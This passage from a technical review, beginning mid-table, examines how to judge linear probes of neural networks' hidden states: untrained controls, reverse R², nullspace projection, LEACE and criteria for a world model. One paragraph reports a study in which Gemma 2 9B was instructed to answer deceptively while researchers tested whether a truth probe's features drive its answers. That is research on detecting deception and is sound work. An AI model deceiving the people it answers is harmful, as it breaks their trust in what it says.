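| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
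| Random network, linear | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels, linear | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of learning, because a linear probe on the pixels does equally well. The ball is the only variable with room to improve on the pixel probe, but its baselines are the badly fitted ones discussed earlier. Zhang's comparison therefore does not show how much of the ball's position a probe could read from an untrained network.

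In IRIS, a probe could read the ball's horizontal position about equally well from the part that converts images into tokens (R² of 0.83) and from the transformer, which predicts the future (0.84 to 0.85). Most of the readable information was therefore present before the transformer processed the tokens. Velocity would have been a better test of the transformer because, unlike position, it is not visible in a single image, but Zhang probed only single frames for positions and scores.

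DIAMOND's R² for the same variable was as low as −1.45 in the early stages, rose to 0.78 in the last stage before the bottleneck and peaked at 0.81 in the bottleneck. Zhang suggests that the shortcuts carry visual detail past the bottleneck, so the bottleneck can encode the more abstract state. But the peak was much weaker in Pong, and part of the peak may reflect how well the fixed ridge penalty suited each layer.

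To test whether IRIS uses these variables, Zhang added increasing multiples of a probe's direction to the hidden states of one transformer layer. The size of the shift correlated with the change in the predicted tokens at 0.96 or higher. Zhang concludes that the model uses the encoded variables, but pushing a hidden state further in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. The experiment needed random directions of the same length as a control, and a check that the ball moved in the predicted image. Shifts along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifts along the ball's. This result is more informative than the correlation, though it could also reflect how sensitive the network is to each direction.

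### Changing only what the network predicts

IRIS and DIAMOND differ in both architecture and objective. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture, data and computing budget fixed and varied the model's inputs and prediction targets. In their simulator, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Stiffness mainly affects the force on the finger during contact.

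| Receives touch | Predicts touch | Linear R² for stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.03 |
| Yes | No | −0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.43 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.50 |

A probe could read stiffness only when the model had to predict touch. Receiving touch as an input made no difference by itself, although a recurrent network trained directly on the same inputs could recover stiffness with an R² of 0.78.

How far ahead the models predicted also mattered. When models predicted only the next step, probes had an R² of 0.05 for position and 0.11 for velocity. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.90 and 0.35. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that velocity barely changes the next frame but has a large effect on the frame 16 steps later. With weaker regularisation, next-step prediction was enough for an R² of 0.85 for position, so this effect depends on other training settings.

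Tan and colleagues then trained models on recordings of real robots and probed for the force at the robot's wrist. The probe had an R² of 0.91 on an untrained network that received the force as an input. After training, the R² was 0.88 if the model had to predict force and −0.16 if it did not. Training had only preserved information that the probe could already read, but without the untrained control, the 0.88 would look like learning. The −0.16 is a counterexample to the carry-through hypothesis, because the probe could no longer read an input that the model did not need.

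### A probe in the training loss

A more direct way to make a variable readable is to reward the network for it. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, did this for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The network received 180 distance measurements, compressed to eight numbers, and an LSTM predicted the next eight. The training loss was

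L = L(prediction) + λ · Σ(w·h − f)²

where f is a true variable of the game, h the LSTM's hidden state and w the weights of a linear probe that trains together with the network. The probes covered the bird's height, vertical velocity and rotation. *Improving World Models using Supervision with Co-Evolving Linear Probes* is a workshop paper on the same technique.

All three supervised variables were easier to decode with λ = 64, the highest weight for which Zahorodnii reports results, than with λ = 0. Variables that were not in the loss also became easier to decode than from an untrained network with random weights, but only with λ = 64. Training on prediction alone did not produce this improvement. The comparison used four networks per setting.

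With the extra term, the prediction loss fell as λ rose, and a network with the probe predicted about as well as one twice its size without it. Zahorodnii also fed the networks their own predictions in place of input from the game. Errors grew more slowly with λ = 64 while the bird was flying between pipes, but not while it was passing through the first pair.

Once the probe is part of the loss, its score is no longer independent evidence about the supervised variable. The gradient of the probe term with respect to the hidden state is

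2λ(w·h − f)·w

so every training step pushes the hidden state along w until the probe reads the right value. The network might store the variable in a spare coordinate and give that coordinate no influence on its predictions. The probe would then score an R² of 1 for a variable that the network never uses. Fitting a new probe afterwards would not help, because it would read the same spare coordinate.

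In PokeWorld, Tan and colleagues added training targets from which an object's mass, drag and stiffness could be read. The R² for mass rose from 0.10 to 0.48, but the error in predicting the effect of a push did not fall. A linear probe could read drag almost perfectly from gliding objects, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

Variables outside the loss are better evidence than supervised ones, but the two may be correlated. For Flappy Bird, one could first predict each unsupervised variable from the bird's height, velocity and rotation, and use the result as a baseline. The same problem affects Yan and colleagues' model, which adds losses for a robot's state to LeWorldModel. The correlation for the gripper's velocity rose from 0.44 to 0.69. Velocity was not a target, but position was, and a linear probe on two successive states can estimate velocity by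 subtracting one position from the other.

Behaviour is a more independent test. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with robot models that often ignored their instructions. During training, the researchers added linear probes that had to identify the object named in the instruction, then removed the probes before testing. One model's success rate rose from 5.1% to 65.1%.

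### Which comparisons isolate architecture

Most of the comparisons in these studies change more than the architecture.

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel | Architecture, objective, width, training data and image size |
| LeWorldModel on true states and on images | Input, encoder, predictor and strength of regularisation |
| LeWorldModel on mixed and unmixed states | Coordinates of the input |
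| IRIS and DIAMOND | Architecture, objective and size |
| PokeWorld models with different targets | Objective |
| LeWorldModel with and without Yan and colleagues' added losses | Objective |
| Flappy Bird networks with λ = 0 and λ = 64 | Objective |

Zhang and colleagues built a version of LeWorldModel that computes a separate motion code from the differences between successive encodings. They then swapped its encoder, which comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture. On CartPole, replacing the small convolutional encoder with a vision transformer raised the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true velocity from 0.30 to 0.91. A convolutional encoder with about 13 times as many parameters stayed at 0.30, so size alone does not explain the gain. However, the transformer version also had a different predictor and different optimiser settings. On Pendulum, the correlation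 fell slightly with the transformer, from 0.88 to 0.83.

In the cleaner swap, Zhang and colleagues changed only how the predictor combines three frames. One version joined the frames' encodings into a single vector, and the other processed them in sequence with a GRU. They started each model from pairs of states with the same position and opposite velocities, then measured how far its two predictions moved apart, as a fraction of the true separation. On CartPole, the fraction was 0.21 for the joined encodings and 0.69 for the GRU. On a task with a freely moving ball, it was 0.89 for the joined encodings and 0.62 for the GRU, so which architecture used velocity better depended on the task. Velocity probes stayed at chance with the GRU, but they read the encoding of a single frame, which could not contain velocity, rather than the GRU's state, which could.

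## Testing what a good score means

A probe's score for a variable can beat every control even if the variable is a minor part of the hidden state or the later layers do not use it. Reverse R² measures how much of the hidden state the variable accounts for. To find out whether the network uses the variable, researchers remove it from the hidden state and run the rest of the network.

### Reverse R², its ceiling and spectral concentration

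Kutluozen and colleagues predict every coordinate of the hidden state h from the variables z with a linear regression, and define

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ(z) is the best linear prediction and h̄ is the average hidden state.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is z, with variance 1, and the second is unrelated variation with variance 9. A probe that reads only the first coordinate predicts z exactly, so forward R² is 1. Predicting the hidden state from z explains all of the first coordinate and none of the second, which is 1 out of a total variance of 10, so reverse R² is 0.1.

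Reverse R² can also be low because the hidden state varies in so many directions that no single variable could explain much of it. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compute a ceiling. A linear prediction from r independent variables can vary in at most r directions, so at best it captures the r directions with the most variance:

ceiling = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

The λ are the variances along the hidden state's d principal directions, ordered from largest to smallest. Dividing reverse R² by the ceiling gives the share of the attainable variance that the variables explain.

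Spectral concentration measures whether the leading directions follow the variables, regardless of how much variance those directions have. It is the reverse R² for the r leading directions after each is rescaled to a variance of 1. The table shows all the measures for three hidden states that contain a single variable z. Forward R² is 1 in every row.

| Variance of z's coordinate | Other coordinates | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
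|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One with variance 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 9 | One with variance 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Eight with variance 1 each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, z explains only a fifth of the variance, but no other single variable could explain more.

### Weight decay

Training can change reverse R² without changing forward R². In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, the network trained to report two variables had a reverse R² of 0.99 with strong weight decay and 0.78 without it, while forward R² stayed at 1.000. Their explanation is that reading a variable from a direction with little variance requires large output weights, so a penalty on weights pushes the variable into high-variance directions. This is plausible, but the penalty applied to all the weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of penalizing the output weights.

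Spectral concentration was less reliable in wide networks. With random weights, it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024, although reverse R² stayed low.

### Trained and untrained vision models

On the drawn scenes with people and animals, training raised reverse R² much more than forward R². The table gives averages over the two drawing styles for the 12 position coordinates.

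| Probed vector | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S, trained | 0.257 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| DINOv3-B, trained | 0.188 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DINOv3-L, trained | 0.169 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DINOv3-B, untrained | 0.023 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Raw pixels (32 × 32) | 0.166 | 0.42 | not reported |

For DINOv3-B, reverse R² is about eight times as high with trained weights as with random ones. In the trained network, 17 principal directions cover 90% of the variance that the positions explain, compared with 55 to 59 in untrained networks. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the trained models lie between a random feature map and a network whose hidden state is mostly a linear function of the positions.

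This result is less impressive when compared with the raw pixels. Positions explain about as much of the variance in the raw image as in DINOv3-B's hidden states, and a larger share of the ceiling. The untrained network scores far below its own input, so training may only have reversed the loss that random layers cause.

Reverse R² falls as the DINOv3 models grow, even though forward R² rises from 0.86 to 0.91. The fall may not be a defect, because a larger general-purpose model can encode more information besides the positions. The trend is based on three models from one family.

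### Probes that move between drawing styles

Kutluozen and colleagues also tested cross-condition generalisation by fitting probes on one drawing style and evaluating them on the other. They first subtracted each style's average hidden state so that the test would depend only on the directions that encode position.

| DINOv3-B, averaged over image patches | Correlation within a style | Correlation across styles |
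|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Untrained | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Both networks lost accuracy, but the gap between them did not shrink. For the animals, the trained network's correlation across styles was about 0.76 and the untrained network's was close to zero. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence of learned structure.

A correlation ignores errors of scale, which were very large here. When they probed DINOv3-B's summary vector instead of the patch average, R² across styles fell as low as −58.8. After they rescaled the predictions using half of the new style's scenes, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained networks. The advantage of training varies between models, and for CLIP the correlation across styles was 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random ones.

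### Benchmarks where untrained networks score higher

On three standard sets of computer-generated images, untrained networks often had the higher reverse R².

| Images | Model | Reverse R², trained | Reverse R², untrained | Share of ceiling, trained | Share of ceiling, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3-B | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| dSprites | CLIP-B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
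| 3D Shapes | DINOv3-B | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP-B | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3-B | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| MPI3D | CLIP-B | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

These images show a single object against a plain background, so its position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. An untrained network whose output stays close to its input can therefore score high without learning anything. Dividing by the ceiling reverses the order for DINOv3-B on MPI3D but not on the other two datasets.

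The encoding of the variables also matters. In the table, cyclic variables are encoded as a sine and a cosine, and categories are left out. When Kutluozen and colleagues encoded every variable as a plain number, DINOv3-B's deficit of 0.56 on 3D Shapes became a lead of 0.08. On photographs of celebrities, where the variables were 40 yes-or-no attributes, the trained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for the untrained models.

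### Faithful encodings with low scores

Kutluozen and colleagues warn that their measures underrate variables encoded along a curve or in directions with little variance, so a low reverse R² does not show that a network encodes a variable badly.

A pendulum that can swing all the way round shows the effect of a curve. Let the hidden state be (cos θ, sin θ), with the angle θ spread evenly between −π and π. The state contains the angle and nothing else, yet regressing it on θ gives

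reverse R² = Cov(sin θ, θ)² / Var(θ) = 1 / (π²/3) = 0.30

since the covariance with the sine is 1, the covariance with the cosine is 0, and the total variance of the hidden state is 1. Forward R² is only 0.61. If the researcher uses the sine and cosine as the variables, both scores are 1. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that does not require the researcher to guess the right functions. It fits them together with the weights that predict them, and the paper applies it to the coordinates of places in the United States.

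A variable can also be important to a network while explaining little of the variance in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, used the same measure on networks trained to report both the value of one bit in a 32-bit string and the parity of four other bits. The networks learned both perfectly, but the single bit explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Training on parity first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

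Lampinen and colleagues then took the difference between the predicted hidden states for odd and even parity, and added multiples of it to the hidden states of one network. This reversed the network's outputs for parity without affecting its outputs for the single bit. Reversing the parity outputs took a smaller change than reversing the single-bit outputs, as one would expect if parity occupies a smaller range.

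Architecture affects these shares too. When image networks were trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape, colour explained the most variance in plain convolutional networks, while shape explained the most in ResNets, which have residual connections. This difference largely disappeared in a task with three objects per image. A difference in reverse R² between two architectures therefore needs the same controls as a difference in forward R².

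### Deleting the probe's direction

To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the hidden state:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

where w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. They then run the remaining layers. If the network's accuracy drops, they conclude that it needed the variable, and if accuracy stays the same, that it did not.

Jiang found that neither conclusion is justified, because deleting the probe's direction usually leaves the variable in the hidden states. Jiang deleted this direction in 60 small networks, covering five architectures and three tasks, and fitted a new probe to the altered hidden states. In 58 of the 60, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Deleting every direction that a multi-class probe uses did not remove the variable either.

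Jiang explains this with a hidden state that holds two copies of a variable, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the next layer uses the first copy, the network fails even though y is still available. If the next layer uses the second, the network is unaffected even though it depends entirely on y.

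The example assumes that the probe ignores one copy. If the probe weighted both copies equally, deleting its direction would remove both. *LEACE* (2023) gives a more general explanation. It proves that no linear predictor of a class can beat a constant guess, on any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. Deleting a probe's direction does not usually make these averages equal, because training also adjusts the probe's weights to cancel noise.

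Let y be 0 or 1 and let the hidden state be (y + n, n), where n is noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Deleting that direction from the hidden state leaves (y/2 + n, y/2 + n). The class averages become (0, 0) and (½, ½), and a new probe still separates the classes perfectly. The LEACE method also computes y as the first coordinate minus the second, but subtracts it along (1, 0), the difference between the original class averages. This leaves (n, n), which contains no information about y.

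*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE never has to remove more than one direction for a variable with two values, and that a nonlinear predictor may still recover the variable afterward. Even a linear classifier can sometimes be more accurate than chance. In the exclusive-or example, both classes have the average (½, ½), but a straight boundary still classifies three of the four states correctly.

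### Nullspace projection with random controls

Jiang used nullspace projection to remove more of the variable. One fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or a preset limit is reached. One then deletes all the collected directions while the network runs. Because deleting many directions can damage any network, Jiang also deleted equally many random directions. The drop is

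(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On parity and permutations, this drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of small architecture and task. With random directions, it was at most 0.04. Jiang reports that deleting only the probe's own direction had caused a drop of at most 4.9%, which by itself would suggest that the networks barely used the variable. However, the same paper reports single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for parity in another test, so the size of the contrast seems to depend on the procedure.

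The exception was Mamba on parity, with an average drop of 0.46. In one run, a new probe was right only 51% of the time after the deletion, but the network still solved the task. This is puzzling, since parity was the network's output and the deletion was at its last layer. The final normalisation may have made parity readable again, or the penalty may have kept the probe from finding a weak remaining signal.

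Jiang then repeated the test on the fine-tuned Pythia and Mamba models.

| Model | Task | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Parity | 98% | 54% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M | Parity | 98% | 64% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | Bracket depth | 99% | 42% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M | Bracket depth | 99% | 49% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

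The parity results are strong evidence that both models depend on the deleted directions. The bracket-depth result for Pythia is harder to interpret, because the deletion removed 256 of 768 directions and deleting random directions also did considerable damage. Only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned models reached chance before the limit of 256 deleted directions, and the drops varied widely between seeds.

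Because the removal was incomplete, Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds. But the drops could also be too large, since nullspace projection may delete other useful information along with the variable. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the network uses them. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that stronger interventions generally removed a property more completely but also disturbed other properties more.

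*LEACE* shows how much the choice of removal method can affect the result. In the language model BERT, 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, yet a probe could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common label. The LEACE method erased all linear information about part of speech by removing only 17 dimensions. In Llama 7B, using LEACE to remove part of speech from every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also removes all linear information raised the loss to 3.24. That increase is about two and a half times as large, so using the older method alone would have made part of speech seem that much more important.

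### The most readable layer and the most sensitive one

Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at each layer of the pretrained models in turn. This shows where a model is sensitive to that direction, but it does not test whether the model needs the variable.

| Model, bracket depth | Most readable block | Drop there | Most sensitive block | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12th of 12 | 19% | 8th | 30% |
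| Mamba-130M | 24th of 24 | 0.7% | 20th | 46% |

A larger Pythia model showed the same pattern. Jiang's claim that the most readable and most sensitive layers differ in every pretrained model in the study holds only for bracket depth. On parity and permutations, the last block of Pythia-160M was both the most readable and the most sensitive. BERT reversed the order in the table: removing part-of-speech information did the most damage in layer 11, although probes read it best in earlier layers. Choosing where to intervene by the highest probe score can therefore miss the layer where an intervention has the most effect.

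### When a deletion has little effect

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies a small recurrent transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by refining its hidden states over several steps. Linear probes read rule violations and the validity of a path with about 90% accuracy, but deleting the probes' directions had no more effect than deleting random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that a variable can be readable without playing a part in the computation. That may be true, but given Jiang's result, the deletion supports this conclusion only if new probes also fail on the altered states.

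A network can also use only part of what a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split a truth probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They then deleted three sets of features and counted how often the answer changed.

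| Deleted features | Answers changed on held-out statements |
|---|---|
| Important to both the probe and the model's answer | 12.2% |
| Important to the probe only | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% |

Tiwari and colleagues used the answer's gradient to identify the features that matter to it, which partly explains the higher figure for the shared set. The gap was larger, up to 27% against 6%, when they chose and tested the features on the same statements. The held-out figures suggest that many features specific to the probe have some influence on the answer.

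### Conditions for a world model

In a 2025 paper, Li and colleagues set out what a researcher must show before saying that a network has a world model. The basic definition requires a simple function from the network's hidden state to a simplified description of the world, such as the contents of a board. The other conditions rule out trivial cases or make the claim stronger.

| Condition | What it requires | Tests that bear on it |
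|---|---|---|
| Simple map | A simple function reads the variable from the hidden state | Forward R² or accuracy |
| Learned | No equally simple function reads it from the input | Probes on the input, floors, untrained controls |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads it from the output | Probes on the output |
| Causal | It determines some aspect of the output | Edits to the encoded value, nullspace projection |
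| Causally complete | It determines the entire output | Comparing inputs that share the same world state |

Li and colleagues also define a local world model, which has to work only for some inputs. They expect local models to be the most one can find in general-purpose systems. Transfer between drawing styles is relevant here because it shows whether one simple map covers both.

None of the conditions requires the variable to dominate the hidden state. The parity variable in Lampinen and colleagues' networks explained little variance but controlled one of the outputs. Reverse R² therefore measures something separate from these conditions, except when it is exactly 1. In that case, the hidden state is a function of the variables alone, and so is everything the network computes from it, which would make the model causally complete. A reverse R² of 0.99 would not guarantee this, because the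 network could still use the remaining 1% of the variance.

The emergent condition limits what Jiang's experiments can show. Jiang trained the networks to output parity, permutations and bracket depth, so an accurate network had to compute them. The large drops show that nullspace projection detects use in networks that were certain to use these quantities. This is a good test of the method, but it doesn't show that a world model emerged. The beliefs in the Mess3 process also fail this condition, since they are a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities. The board in Othello-GPT is a better candidate, because the legal next moves don't determine the colour of many discs.

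Changing a variable to a chosen value is more convincing evidence for the causal condition than deleting it. A deletion can lower accuracy just by damaging the network. The edits to Othello-GPT led it to produce the legal moves for the altered board, which damage alone is unlikely to do.

One consequence of causal completeness is testable without editing anything. If the board and the player to move determined Othello-GPT's entire output, the network would have to make the same predictions for any two games that reach the same position by different moves. Li and colleagues note that the network also relies on brittle rules of thumb. They accept approximate agreement with their conditions, which means the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

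Architecture also affects the causal tests. At each layer of a transformer, information is spread across the hidden states at all positions. Researchers usually edit only the latest position, so later layers can use attention to retrieve the original information from earlier positions. This is why the Othello-GPT edits had to cover several layers. A single-layer recurrent network can't retrieve the original information this way, because its current state contains all the information it has about the past. The same edit could therefore have a weaker effect in a transformer even if both networks rely equally on the variable.
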